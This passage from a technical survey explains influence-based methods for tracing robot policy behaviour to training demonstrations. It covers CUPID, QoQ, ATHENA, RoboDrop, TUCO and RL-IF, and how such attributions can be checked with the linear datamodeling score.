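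Quality labels were again a poor guide to a demonstration's effect. DemInf, an existing method that favours varied but predictable demonstrations, kept more of the highly rated ones than CUPID did, yet CUPID's policies performed as well or better. Even removing demonstrations in order of label, worst first, lowered success on two of the three tasks. The researchers also tried replacing action influence with the similarity between the situations in a demonstration and those in successful rollouts. This did worse than CUPID on every task, which supports estimating influence after a similarity search rather than relying on the search alone.

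The ranking settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square, and after 50 to 100 on Transport. With 25 rollouts per policy, comparing the success rates of two policies would reliably reveal only a difference of at least about 32 percentage points, if one of them succeeds 80 percent of the time. CUPID needs fewer rollouts than such a comparison because it uses every action in a rollout as well as the outcome, and because it only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. A stable ranking could still be wrong, and estimating the size of an effect takes more rollouts than ranking it.

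The real-robot tests used one arm and one camera, with 25 rollouts for scoring and 25 for testing. The filtering shares in the table come from Agia and colleagues' project page, and the rest of the data comes from the paper.

| Task | Demonstrations | Share filtered out | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-8: tie a rope in a figure-eight pattern | 160, evenly split over four quality levels | 66% | 38% improvement, averaged over filtering and selection |
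| TuckBox: tuck a bin under a shelf | 80 slides, 40 pick-and-place | 66% | from 0% to 84–88% |
| Bookshelf: pull out a book | 60 sideways pulls, 60 upward pulls | 50% | from 44% to 84% |

In Figure-8, the good demonstrations keep a steady pace, and the poorer ones include hesitations and retries. CUPID mostly kept the good ones, and adding the quality score improved the result further. The success rates come from each policy's last checkpoint, so they don't show how much success would vary between training runs on the same data.

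### Tracing a failure to a strategy

In TuckBox, the original policy slid the bin with the shifted weight every time and never succeeded. Demo-SCORE, the older method that identified the wrong cause in the bookshelf task, couldn't run because it had no successes to learn from. CUPID gave the lowest ranks mainly to sliding demonstrations. DemInf and CUPID-Quality treated the pick-and-place demonstrations as poor because they varied more. These two methods removed both kinds of demonstration more evenly than CUPID did, and their policies kept sliding the bin.

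CUPID's result is better than its theory can explain. If a policy fails in every possible rollout, a tiny reweighting of the data leaves its success rate at zero, so the exact performance influence of every demonstration is zero. The calculated scores were not zero, probably because they were estimated from only 25 rollouts and used the replacement for log π. When every return is −1, those scores rank demonstrations by how strongly they support the actions the robot took, measured with the policy's gradients. CUPID then works like a similarity search that depends on the policy. It can find the demonstrations behind a failing strategy, but its scores provide no evidence that another strategy would succeed, and in TuckBox the only alternative in the data happened to work.

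The amount of filtering was also favourable. The researchers started from about nine tenths of the dataset, or roughly 108 demonstrations, probably about 72 of them slides. Filtering out 66 percent removes about 71, so a perfect ranking would leave almost only pick-and-place demonstrations. An engineer with an unfamiliar failure wouldn't know how many to remove.

A low score depends on the test as well as on the demonstration. With the original bin, sliding would have succeeded and the returns would have been positive, so the same sliding demonstrations could have ranked near the top. An investigator who reports that these demonstrations caused the failure therefore has to specify which bin was used in the test.

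### Tracing a failure to a misleading cue

The Bookshelf data contain 60 demonstrations with a free-standing book against a white background, 20 with another book stacked on top against a white background, and 40 with the stacked arrangement against a dark background. The right motion was sideways in 60 of the 80 demonstrations against white and in none of the 40 against the dark background. A policy could therefore do fairly well by choosing its motion from the background alone.

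CUPID attributed the failures to demonstrations of sideways pulls against a white background. Demo-SCORE attributed them to the stacked book instead, and filtering on that basis could make the problem worse by removing the demonstrations that show how to handle a stack.

The ranking alone doesn't establish that the background was the cue. Every sideways demonstration has both a white background and a free-standing book, so a list of the harmful demonstrations fits either explanation. The researchers knew about the background because they had built the dataset around it. An engineer without that knowledge could use the influence scores to choose which demonstrations to compare when looking for such a cue. To test the background, she could put a dark cloth behind the shelf and run the original policy again. If it then pulls the stacked book upwards, the background matters.

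### Using a small policy to choose data for π0

Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on the Figure-8 and TuckBox data that CUPID had chosen for the small diffusion policies. Each fine-tuning took about 15 hours on two consumer graphics cards. For TuckBox, they worded the instruction so that it favoured neither sliding nor lifting. In both tasks, π0 did significantly better with the chosen demonstrations than with the full set. Poor demonstrations or a fragile strategy in the data still hurt its performance, despite its pretraining on many robots and tasks.

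This suggests a way to investigate a large policy with less compute: train a small one on the same post-training demonstrations, trace the small one's failures, and test the findings on the large one. This should work when the demonstrations themselves are at fault, as with a strategy that fails on the changed bin. The researchers caution that the same demonstration can affect different policies differently. π0 started with a higher success rate than the diffusion policy, but with the chosen data it only matched the diffusion policy or did slightly worse. Nor can studying a small policy identify the effects of π0's pretraining data, because the small policy never learned from them. Xu and colleagues, among others, have since adapted influence functions directly to larger policies.

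### What a ranked list leaves out

CUPID ranks demonstrations, but the engineer must decide how many to remove. Agia and colleagues also say that they don't yet know which properties of a dataset determine whether filtering helps, and that their method doesn't describe what the influential demonstrations have in common.

Scoring demonstrations one by one also ignores how they overlap. Suppose demonstrations A and B each help only with bins on the left, and C helps only with bins on the right. If all three have the same total score, CUPID might keep A and B and drop C. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps each demonstration's separate effect on each rollout, and prefers demonstrations whose pattern of effects differs from those already chosen. Zhu and colleagues used this method to choose simulated demonstrations for training alongside real ones. On three real-robot tasks, success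 was 65, 35 and 80 points higher than with all the simulated demonstrations, and also higher than with the same number chosen at random. An investigator could also use the separate effects to check whether two failures have the same source in the data.

Scores estimated from only a few rollouts are noisy. Agia and colleagues suggest reducing the noise with techniques from reinforcement learning. A common one subtracts the average return from each rollout's return, but in TuckBox, where every rollout had the same return, this would have made every score zero. They note that averaging over several trained policies would probably help too, though they used only one.

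### Scoring against demonstrations instead of rollouts

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, avoid rollouts by using a few held-out demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Their method, QoQ, asks which training data would help the policy reproduce those demonstrations. It drops the Hessian and rescales every gradient to length 1, so the score of a recorded moment is

score(s, a) = largest value of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a) over all held-out moments (s′, a′)

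where g is the rescaled gradient of the policy's log-probability. A high score means that the recorded moment and some held-out moment pull the weights in nearly the same direction. Lee and colleagues take the largest value instead of an average because a held-out demonstration mixes several behaviours, and reaching for an object reveals little about the value of a recorded grasp. They then average the scores over each episode and keep whole episodes. When they selected single moments, they got many near-identical grasps and too little of everything else.

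QoQ's training sets, unlike CUPID's, usually contained failed episodes, which makes the selection task easier. One simulated test mixed 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in the right bin, and used ten other successes for scoring. In the half that QoQ kept, 99.4 percent of the recorded moments came from successes, compared with 67.8 percent for Behavior Retrieval. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 76.0 percent for the best policy from a similarity search. On a real robot that had to grasp a banana, QoQ's policy had a success rate of 86.7 percent, and the best alternative 56.7 percent. That test fine-tuned the much larger GR00T N1, but gradients from only its action-producing layers identified successful episodes about as well as gradients from all layers.

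Another test comes closer to tracing behaviour to episodes. The training set held 80 successful episodes of a robot moving a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum, and the target object was a banana. A policy trained on the half that QoQ ranked highest succeeded in 93.3 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent for a policy trained on the half that Behavior Retrieval selected. QoQ identified useful episodes even though none showed a banana.

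The rescaling makes QoQ less suitable for estimating how large an effect is. In the one-weight policy, the gradients for the actions 0.2 and 1.0 are +0.2 and −0.6. Rescaled to length 1, they become +1 and −1, which preserves their directions but loses the threefold difference in their size. Taking the maximum has a similar drawback, since an episode that helps with one held-out moment may harm the policy at many others. However, Lee and colleagues found that averaging over the held-out moments instead, which they liken to CUPID with only successful rollouts, gave worse policies on the banana task. That comparison doesn't cover CUPID's use of failed rollouts.

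In TuckBox, the choice of held-out demonstrations can hide the problem with sliding. If an engineer drew them at random from the original data, two thirds would be slides, and all of them would have succeeded with the original bin. Nothing in that sample would lead QoQ to rank sliding demonstrations low. QoQ would favour pick-and-place only if she supplied pick-and-place examples, and to do that she would already need to suspect that pick-and-place was better.

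Lee and colleagues also offer a version that uses rollouts, subtracting each episode's score against failures from its score against successes. When they tried it on a cabinet-opening policy with 5 successful and 15 failed rollouts, the retrained policy did better than the original. Like CUPID, this version needs the robot. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) objects that both methods can score new data only after a training run or rollouts. This limitation matters to a developer choosing which recordings to train on, but less to an accident investigator, who already has a trained policy and at least one failed rollout.

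## Extending influence estimates to large, mixed-data policies

Agia and colleagues applied CUPID to diffusion policies with about 24 million weights, each trained on a single task. π0 has 3.3 billion weights, about 140 times as many, and developers often fine-tune it on dozens of tasks at once. Like CUPID, ATHENA scores each demonstration by its estimated effect on rollout success. To make this work for π0, Xu and colleagues had to change how they shrink gradients, invert the Hessian, represent the robot's actions and compare demonstrations of different tasks.

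### Shrinking the gradients

A single gradient of π0 has 3.3 billion entries and takes up about 13 gigabytes. The simulated dataset that Xu and colleagues scored has 560,500 recorded moments, so storing every gradient would take more than 7 petabytes. CUPID avoids this by projecting each gradient down to a few thousand numbers, but it has to build the full gradient first. With π0, even a GPU with 140 gigabytes of memory can process only one moment at a time. Xu and colleagues estimate the computation at about 8,005 GPU-hours, or 51 seconds per moment.

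ATHENA never builds the full gradient. Most of a policy's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is the error signal at that output. Two short lists, δ and x, therefore determine the whole table of gradients. ATHENA shrinks each list with its own table of random numbers, A or B, and multiplies the results:

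shrunken gradient = (Aδ)(Bx)ᵀ

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and the engineer wants to reduce its million gradient entries to 100 numbers. Projecting them directly takes 100 million multiplications. Shrinking each 1,000-number list to ten numbers and then multiplying the two short lists together takes about 20,000. The result exactly matches a full projection with a random table built from A and B, so the factoring itself adds no error. The technique, which comes from a language-model method called LoGRA, cut this part of the work to 23.2 GPU-hours, or about 0.15 seconds per moment.

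### Inverting the Hessian

ATHENA approximates the Hessian from the projected gradients, as TRAK does, but keeps only the r directions in which the training gradients are largest overall. The score of a training moment for a rollout moment is then

score = Σ aₖbₖ / (σₖ² + λ), summed over the r directions

where aₖ and bₖ are the two gradients' components along direction k, σₖ² is the total squared size of the training gradients in that direction, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by numbers near zero. This reduced the cost of the step from 50 to 2.5 GPU-hours. With the factored projection, the total for 50 tasks fell from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours.

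Dropping directions could do more harm in tracing behaviour than in choosing data. If σₖ² is 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another, and λ is small, the second direction counts several thousand times as much for the same gradient. The full formula therefore gives the most weight to directions in which few training examples have sizeable gradients, and ATHENA drops these directions. If only three episodes in a large dataset show a robot dragging a bin, much of their effect might lie in a dropped direction, which would make their scores too low.

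### A substitute for the likelihood of an action

π0 generates its actions by flow matching. In training, the computer mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε in some proportion t, and the network v learns the direction that leads from the action to the noise:

x = tε + (1 − t)a

loss = average of ‖v(x, s, t) − (ε − a)‖²

To act, the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps. As with CUPID's diffusion policies, this makes the log-probability of an action hard to calculate. ATHENA replaces the log-probability with the average of ‖v‖², the squared size of the network's output around the action the robot took. If the action is 0.4 and the noise is 1.2, the correct direction is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. A network that outputs 0.7 then has a loss of (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01, while the replacement is 0.7² = 0.49.

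The replacement doesn't need a recorded correct action for each rollout moment. It resembles the squared noise prediction in CUPID, but ATHENA uses it only for rollouts and keeps the ordinary training loss for demonstrations. However, a likely action can have a large or small squared output size, so a positive score doesn't strictly mean that a demonstration made the robot's action more likely. The scores therefore have to be tested by retraining.

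### Tasks that crowd out other tasks

Influence scores have different scales in different tasks, because the tasks differ in length, in the motions they need and in how much they affect one another. A single shared ranking can therefore favour some tasks over others. Xu and colleagues ranked 120 demonstrations from each of six real-robot tasks together and kept the top two thirds. These included 115 demonstrations of picking fruit, 113 of fetching items from a shelf and 104 of wiping a whiteboard, but only 13 of stacking bowls.

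To prevent this, ATHENA adds up each demonstration's effects on rollouts of its own task and, separately, its effects on rollouts of all other tasks. It ranks the demonstrations by each sum, rescales the ranks so that the best demonstrations score close to 1 and the worst close to 0, and multiplies the two scores. A demonstration that scores 0.9 on its own task and 0.5 on the others gets 0.45, while one that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.49. With this rule, all six tasks kept a reasonable share of their demonstrations.

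An investigator who relies on the combined score can miss episodes that matter mainly for one task. Suppose the episodes of pushing chairs and crates strongly affect how the household robot moves a bin, but have little effect on 48 other tasks. Their cross-task rank could be mediocre. The investigator should therefore look at the effects on the bin rollouts before ATHENA adds them to the effects on other tasks. The calculation already produces these numbers, but it doesn't put demonstrations from different tasks on a common scale, so she still couldn't say whether the chair episodes mattered more than the bin demonstrations.

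### Did the selected demonstrations train better policies?

The simulated test used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, with 2,500 demonstrations totalling 9.34 hours. The table gives average success in percent for π0, and for π0.5 trained on the demonstrations that ATHENA chose using π0. Xu and colleagues call the share removed ρ. Scenes in the randomised tests varied more than those in the training data.

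| Share removed | π0, clean | π0, randomised | π0.5, clean | π0.5, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.4 | 57.0 | 25.7 |
| 10% | 44.7 | 17.7 | 67.3 | 37.8 |
| 25% | 42.0 | 14.8 | 64.2 | 37.2 |
| 50% | 43.4 | 17.3 | 63.3 | 34.2 |
| 75% | 35.4 | 12.4 | 53.9 | 26.7 |
| 90% | 23.9 | 9.7 | 37.9 | 16.8 |

π0 did as well with half of the demonstrations as with all of them, so many were redundant. The small gains are less convincing. Removing a quarter of the data gave worse results than removing half, which suggests that differences of two or three points come partly from chance in training. Removing demonstrations at random also brought some improvement.

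The gains for π0.5 look much larger. When ATHENA removed a tenth of the data, π0.5 gained 10.3 points in clean tests, but four tasks account for 6.4 of those points. In one of them, pressing a bell, the policy trained on all the data succeeded in 6 percent of clean trials and 85 percent of randomised ones, which are supposed to be harder. A policy trained on a tenth of the data succeeded in 76 percent of clean trials. The full-data policy may have come from an unlucky training run. Repeating that run with other random seeds would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of demonstrations.

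On the real robot, π0 succeeded in 102 of 150 trials (68 percent) when trained on the two thirds of the 720 demonstrations that ATHENA chose, compared with 90 (60 percent) when trained on the full set and 75 (50 percent) when trained on a random two thirds. Chance could explain the difference between ATHENA's selection and the full set. The larger difference between ATHENA's selection and the random one is stronger evidence that ATHENA's ranking is informative.

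Two of the real tasks also come closer to tracing a failure. In one, the robot had to move a box under a shelf, dragging it if the way was clear and lifting it over an obstacle if not. Half of the demonstrations showed dragging, on a dark tablecloth with other objects around. A third showed lifting over an obstacle, on a light tablecloth with no other objects. Only a sixth showed lifting over an obstacle with other objects around. The trained policy sometimes dragged the box into the obstacle, apparently because it relied on the tablecloth or the other objects. ATHENA's selection increased the share of the smallest group, and success rose from 52 to 74 percent. In the other task, stacking bowls, a third of the demonstrations started with the left arm and the rest with the right. The policy sometimes moved both arms towards different bowls at once and got stuck. Selection raised success from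 56 to 68 percent. These results resemble CUPID's with the book and the recycling bin, but in a policy more than a hundred times larger. Here too, though, the researchers knew how the demonstrations differed.

### Scoring episodes while the policy trains

A newer method, *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), scores post-training episodes during a trial run that passes through the data once, without rollouts or the Hessian. It compares the gradient at each recorded moment with gradients from a small set of demonstrations known to be good, using only the ten moments that look most similar and come from a task with a similar instruction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the moment's gradient and the good ones, so a moment that pushes the weights the opposite way gets a negative score. An episode's score is the average over its moments. To save memory, the method calculates gradients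 only for the part of the policy that produces actions, and compresses each to 4,096 numbers.

RoboDrop's ranking was tested on π0.5 after a tenth of the episodes in LIBERO had been deliberately damaged. When the damage affected the timing between images and actions, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of episodes raised the success rate from 84.0 to 91.6 percent, while removing a random tenth gave 83.4 percent. In the ten-task part of LIBERO, RoboDrop ranked a sound episode above one with timing errors 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for DataMIL and 62 percent for QoQ. When the actions were damaged instead, DataMIL and QoQ ranked the sound episode higher every time, and RoboDrop did so almost every time. The best method therefore depends on what is wrong with the data, which an investigator usually doesn't know in advance.

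On four real-robot tasks with some training episodes from less skilled operators, removing episodes with RoboDrop raised the number of successes from 28 to 54 in 80 rollouts. RoboDrop set the number of episodes to remove by checking whether the scores formed one cluster or two, whereas CUPID leaves that number to the engineer. But part of the gain could have been achieved with less computation. Removing a fifth of the episodes with Behavior Retrieval's similarity search gave 47 successes, compared with 51 when RoboDrop removed the same number.

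RoboDrop identifies episodes that conflict with good demonstrations, but these may not be the episodes that caused a particular behaviour. As with DataMIL, an engineer could use recordings of the dragging as the reference instead. She would then have to score the run that produced the deployed policy, because RoboDrop scores a trial run, then discards it and trains again. The method also starts from pretrained weights, so it can't score the episodes used in pretraining.

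### The cost of scoring pretraining data

ATHENA's figures allow a rough estimate for pretraining. Scoring 9.34 hours of demonstrations took 25.7 GPU-hours, or about 2.75 GPU-hours per hour of data. If the cost grows in proportion to the data, 10,000 hours, roughly what π0's developers collected on their own robots, would take

2.75 × 10,000 ≈ 27,500 GPU-hours

Without ATHENA's shortcuts, the same arithmetic gives 8.6 million GPU-hours. Nobody has run this calculation, and the assumption of proportional growth is only approximately right. In tests by Xu and colleagues with 5 to 50 tasks, 18.6 times as many recorded moments took about 23 times as much computation. If computation kept growing at that slightly faster rate, 10,000 hours of data would take about 48,000 GPU-hours. RoboTwin's demonstrations have about 17 frames a second, so scoring every frame of recordings with 30 frames a second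 would raise the first estimate to about 49,500 GPU-hours.

A company that can pretrain on 10,000 hours of data could probably afford any of these. It could also save the compressed gradients, which would take about 10 terabytes at 4,096 numbers per moment, and reuse them for each new incident with the same policy. It would then only need to calculate the gradients of the new rollouts.

Influence scores computed at this scale might not be meaningful. Xu and colleagues tested their method only on fine-tuning data and caution that its estimates may not carry over to pretraining, an extension they leave to future work. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers may preserve enough detail to distinguish 2,500 demonstrations but not millions of episodes from many robots. The weights also change after pretraining, so a pretraining episode's gradient at the finished policy may not reflect how that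 episode changed the weights during pretraining. Checking the scores would require repeating the pretraining without the highest-ranked episodes. An engineer would also have to collect rollouts on every task for which she wanted to explain the policy's behaviour.

### Episodes that matter together

ATHENA scores demonstrations one by one, as CUPID does, so it too ignores how they overlap. TUCO works instead with influence profiles, each a list of one demonstration's estimated effects on the scored rollouts. Zhu and colleagues split the profile x into two parts:

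x = uŷ + z

Here ŷ is the vector of rollout returns, rescaled to length 1. The number u measures how far the profile points towards success and gives the same information as CUPID's score. The remainder z describes how the demonstration's effects vary between rollouts.

Suppose the household robot completes three rollouts, with the bin on the left, in the middle and on the right. Demonstrations A and B each have the profile (3, 0, 0), and C has (0, 0, 3), so all three have the same total score. Subtracting the average effect of 1 from each entry leaves (2, −1, −1) for A and B, and (−1, −1, 2) for C. If TUCO has already selected A, it selects C over B, because C adds a new direction and B does not.

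TUCO measures this coverage by the volume that the chosen remainders span. At each step, it puts each demonstration's contribution to success and new coverage on a common scale, gives coverage a fifth of the weight, and adds the demonstration with the highest sum. It selects demonstrations with a negative total score only after the positive ones run out, because an unusual pattern of effects doesn't help if the effects are harmful.

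The middle rollout is necessary in this example because the volume calculation treats exactly opposite remainders as the same direction. If the bins were only on the left and right, C's remainder would be the reverse of A's, and C would seem to add no more than B.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether this helps choose simulated demonstrations for a real robot arm. For each of three tasks, they had 1,200 simulated demonstrations and ten successful real runs of a policy trained in simulation. They used the ten runs both to score the simulated demonstrations and as real training data. Each selection method chose 600 simulated demonstrations. The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch on each selection, drawing 20 percent of the training samples from the real runs. The table gives the percentage of successes in 40 new trials per task.

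| Training data | Peg insertion | Stacking cubes | Cupcake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real runs | 15.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| With all 1,200 simulated | 17.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| With 600 at random | 7.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| With 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| With 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |

Random selection did no better on average than training on all the demonstrations, so the improvement came from which demonstrations the methods kept. Most of the improvement came from scoring each demonstration separately, as CUPID does, and coverage added 12.5 points. In simulation, with training repeated over three seeds, TUCO beat separate scoring by only 2.1 points on average. The benefit also depends on the test conditions. When the researchers put a coloured light strip around the peg and the hole, the TUCO policy's success rate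 on that task fell from 82.5 to 25 percent.

For tracing, the profiles may be more useful than the selection. Ten nearly identical episodes should have nearly identical profiles, so an engineer could use the profiles to find groups of episodes to remove together. But TUCO calculates each profile separately and doesn't update it as the selection grows, so it can detect redundant episodes but not two episodes that teach a behaviour only in combination. Zhu and colleagues worked with small policies for single tasks, and note that influence may have a different structure in large VLAs.

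### Through earlier stages of training

An influence function for a fine-tuned policy treats the pretrained weights as a fixed starting point. Tracing a behaviour to pretraining requires estimating how a pretraining example changed those weights and how much of that change remained after fine-tuning. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) derived a score that links a fine-tuned model's predictions to its pretraining examples, and researchers on language and vision models have worked on the problem since.

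The simplest shortcut is to calculate a pretraining example's gradient directly on the fine-tuned model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) explains that this is valid only if both models produce the same kind of output. A language model fine-tuned to follow instructions still produces text, so the shortcut applies. A policy that outputs only motor commands has no loss on a web caption, so the gradient is undefined. Robot pretraining followed by robot post-training is easier to handle if both stages use the same action format.

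The paper's solution is to add a term to the fine-tuning objective, after the fact, that keeps the fine-tuned weights θ close to the pretrained weights θ₀. In its simplest form, fine-tuning then minimises

L(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where α sets how strongly the weights stay put. Differentiating at the minimum, as in the earlier derivation, shows how a small change in the pretrained weights carries over:

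dθ = α (H + αI)⁻¹ dθ₀

H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and I is the identity matrix. For a policy with one weight and α = 1, half of the change remains if H is 1, and a tenth if H is 9. The more firmly the post-training demonstrations determine a weight, the less the pretraining data affect it.

This describes a training run that developers usually didn't carry out. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term that keeps the weights near their starting point, and they stay close mainly because training stops early. A VLA may also go through several stages with different data and losses, each of which would need its own Hessian and another approximation. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the method on a robot policy.

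Developers who start from a downloaded web backbone face a more basic obstacle in tracing a behaviour to its training data, because they usually don't have that data. The influence formula needs the gradient of each candidate example. They could score the image-and-text data they added themselves, at least for policies that still produce text, but not the images from which the backbone first learned to recognise a bin.

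### Into reinforcement learning

When a robot learns from its own practice runs, removing one run also changes which runs come later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependence between data and model, and avoids it by estimating influence only within a single round of practice. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that two counterfactual questions then have different answers, although they have the same answer for a fixed dataset. For the household robot that discovered it could tip the bin over and roll it, the first question is what would happen if the developers deleted the first rolling run but kept all the later ones. Probably very little would change, because hundreds of other runs also taught rolling. The second is what would happen if they deleted that run and let the robot practise again from there, in which case it might never take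 up rolling.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate the answer to the second question. They follow the small change in the weights that results from removing one recorded moment through each later update:

Δ(after) = A Δ(before) + B Δ(start of round)

The first term measures how later training enlarges or shrinks the change. The second accounts for the different data that the altered policy would have collected. In a simulated moon lander, some moments seemed harmful within their own round but improved the policy in the long run, so an estimate limited to one round can be wrong even about whether a moment helped or harmed the policy.

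A test on two simulated walking robots compared the scores with actual retraining over two rounds, in which the retrained policies collected new data. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance. A simpler method that ignores later training reached 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the second term of the formula made almost no difference, but two rounds give a new behaviour little time to spread through the data.

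A correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to identify the practice run that started the rolling, but it can still help to filter data, and Liu and colleagues used their scores to make training more efficient. Applying the method to a VLA would also require the weights at every later update. Unless the developers can replay the training exactly, they would have to store those weights. For a policy the size of π0, 10,000 updates at two bytes per weight would take up 66 terabytes.

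## Checking an attribution before relying on it

An influence score predicts roughly how much a behaviour would change if the policy were retrained without a given episode. Robot studies mostly use an easier test, which is to choose a training set using the scores, train a new policy on it and count how often that policy succeeds. A method can pass this test by choosing useful data and still be wrong about why a robot did one particular thing.

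### What retraining on selected data shows

In ATHENA's box task, Xu and colleagues concluded that the policy dragged the box into the obstacle because it had learned to associate dragging with the tablecloth or the surrounding objects. Their evidence is that success rose when they retrained the policy on the demonstrations ATHENA chose. Removing the other demonstrations as a group could have raised success because the tablecloth had misled the policy, but also because some of those demonstrations were clumsy or because the policy benefited from seeing each remaining one more often. To test the tablecloth explanation, an engineer could change only the tablecloth, run the original policy again and count collisions.

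Agia presents CUPID as causally linking demonstrations to a policy's average return. Even if such a claim is correct, it explains a specific behaviour only if the return measures that behaviour.

A score can also choose good data for a different reason than the one it seems to measure. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, examined a published score that adds up the power at every frequency in the gripper's recorded positions. It looks like a measure of smoothness, but they showed that it equals

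T² × (average squared distance of the gripper from the origin)

where T is the number of recorded moments. Shuffling the positions into a random order would make the motion violently jerky and leave the score unchanged. The average squared distance hardly varies between demonstrations of the same task, so the score ranks them almost purely by length. On RoboMimic's Square task, the 150 demonstrations it preferred were exactly the 150 shortest. Policies trained on them succeeded in 76.0 percent of rollouts, compared with 70.7 percent for a random 150. An engineer who credited smooth motion for that difference would be wrong, although the selection might well have helped.

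### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed a more direct test, the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining. An engineer calculates it as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, such as half of the data.
2. Train a policy on each subset and measure the behaviour.
3. Predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the episodes in that subset.
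4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

A perfect ordering scores 1. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for many test examples and report the average.

Suppose a method scores six episodes by how many percentage points each adds to the household robot's dragging rate: A +30, B +20, C +10, D 0, E −10 and F −20. The engineer trains five policies, each on three of these episodes. The numbers are invented, and a real policy would need far more data.

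| Training subset | Sum of scores | Measured dragging rate | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | +50 | 85% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, D | +30 | 40% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A, C, F | +20 | 90% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C, D, E | 0 | 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B, E, F | −10 | 35% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For m policies without ties, the rank correlation is

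ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6

A score of 0.6 from five policies is weak evidence, because a random ordering would score at least that high about 17 percent of the time. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough when averaging over many test examples. *Daunce* (2025), which presents another attribution method, reports an evaluation with 2,000 random halves of the data and 10,000 test examples.

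Rank correlation ignores the size of effects. In the table, both policies trained with episode A drag in at least 85 percent of trials, and no other policy does so in more than 40 percent. The predictions missed that gap, but the mistake barely lowers the score. Doubling every attribution score would also leave the correlation at 0.6. A high linear datamodeling score therefore supports claims about which data matter more, but not that an episode added 30 points.

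Adding up individual scores also hides how episodes work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different joint effects can produce identical individual scores. Suppose two episodes together raise dragging by 80 points. The Shapley value, a common way to divide the credit, averages what each episode adds over every order in which the two could enter the training set. Each gets 40 points whether the two are redundant or work only in combination, so the scores can't show what removing one would do.

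The test is also weak for behaviours that are common in the data. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes this problem for image generators trained on portraits, where some attributes appear in more than half of the pictures. Removing half of the data leaves many examples, and the model's behaviour may change sharply only once enough of them are gone. With 200 drags among 300 bin episodes, a random half of the episodes would still contain about 100 drags. If 100 are enough to teach dragging, all the retrained policies drag at about the same rate, and ranking them by that rate gives mostly noise. Retraining on smaller subsets would help.

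No robot study appears to have published a linear datamodeling score. Xu and colleagues judged ATHENA, and Dass and colleagues judged DataMIL, by the success of policies trained on the data each method selected. Dass and colleagues had also trained 10,000 small policies on random subsets, and could have held some back to compute the score. The closest result for robots is in *RL-IF*, where predicted and measured effects on simulated walking robots had a rank correlation of about 0.2.

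The computing required doesn't fully explain the gap. Agia and colleagues trained about 500 policies to evaluate CUPID, which is as many as the test needs. For a larger policy that takes 64 GPU-hours to fine-tune, 100 runs would take 6,400 GPU-hours, and covering pretraining would take far more. Rollouts add to this, but an engineer can avoid them by measuring the probability of one recorded action. This would test only whether the scores explain that action, not a whole rollout.

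She would also have to allow for noise in the measured dragging rates. If randomness in training and rollouts caused half of their variance, even perfect predictions would correlate with the measurements at only about 0.7. She could estimate this limit by training several policies on the same subset.

### Accuracy outside robotics

Most evidence on attribution accuracy comes from image and language models. Park and colleagues report that influence functions closely match the results of retraining for linear and other simple models but can perform poorly in deep networks, a weakness Basu and colleagues had documented in 2021. In Park and colleagues' tests, earlier influence estimators did significantly worse than TRAK. Methods that compare a network's internal representations couldn't meaningfully predict the results of retraining, even when the examples they found looked convincing.

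Part of the disagreement may be about what influence functions estimate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* summarises work from 2022 in which Bae and colleagues showed that practical influence calculations can track something other than the result of retraining. The calculations describe how the finished model would respond if an example counted less while the model stayed close to its present state. This estimate can be meaningful even when it disagrees with retraining. For the household robot, making some episodes count less might change the finished policy only slightly and leave the robot dragging, while retraining without them might produce a robot that lifts early and never learns to drag.

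The estimated effect of a group of episodes is usually the sum of the estimates for each episode, which adds a further source of error. Koh and colleagues found in 2019 that estimated and actual group effects often correlated well even when the estimated sizes were far off, though this need not hold in general. An engineer can therefore use the estimates to decide which group to remove first, but she shouldn't report an estimated 30-point effect as if she had measured it.

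Newer methods try to follow training more closely. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the steps of training to calculate how changing each example's weight would affect the final result. Dass and colleagues cite it as evidence that this approach gives very good estimates of model performance. DataMIL uses the same kind of calculation for its larger policies, but only through the last 100 training steps, so MAGIC's accuracy doesn't establish that DataMIL is accurate.

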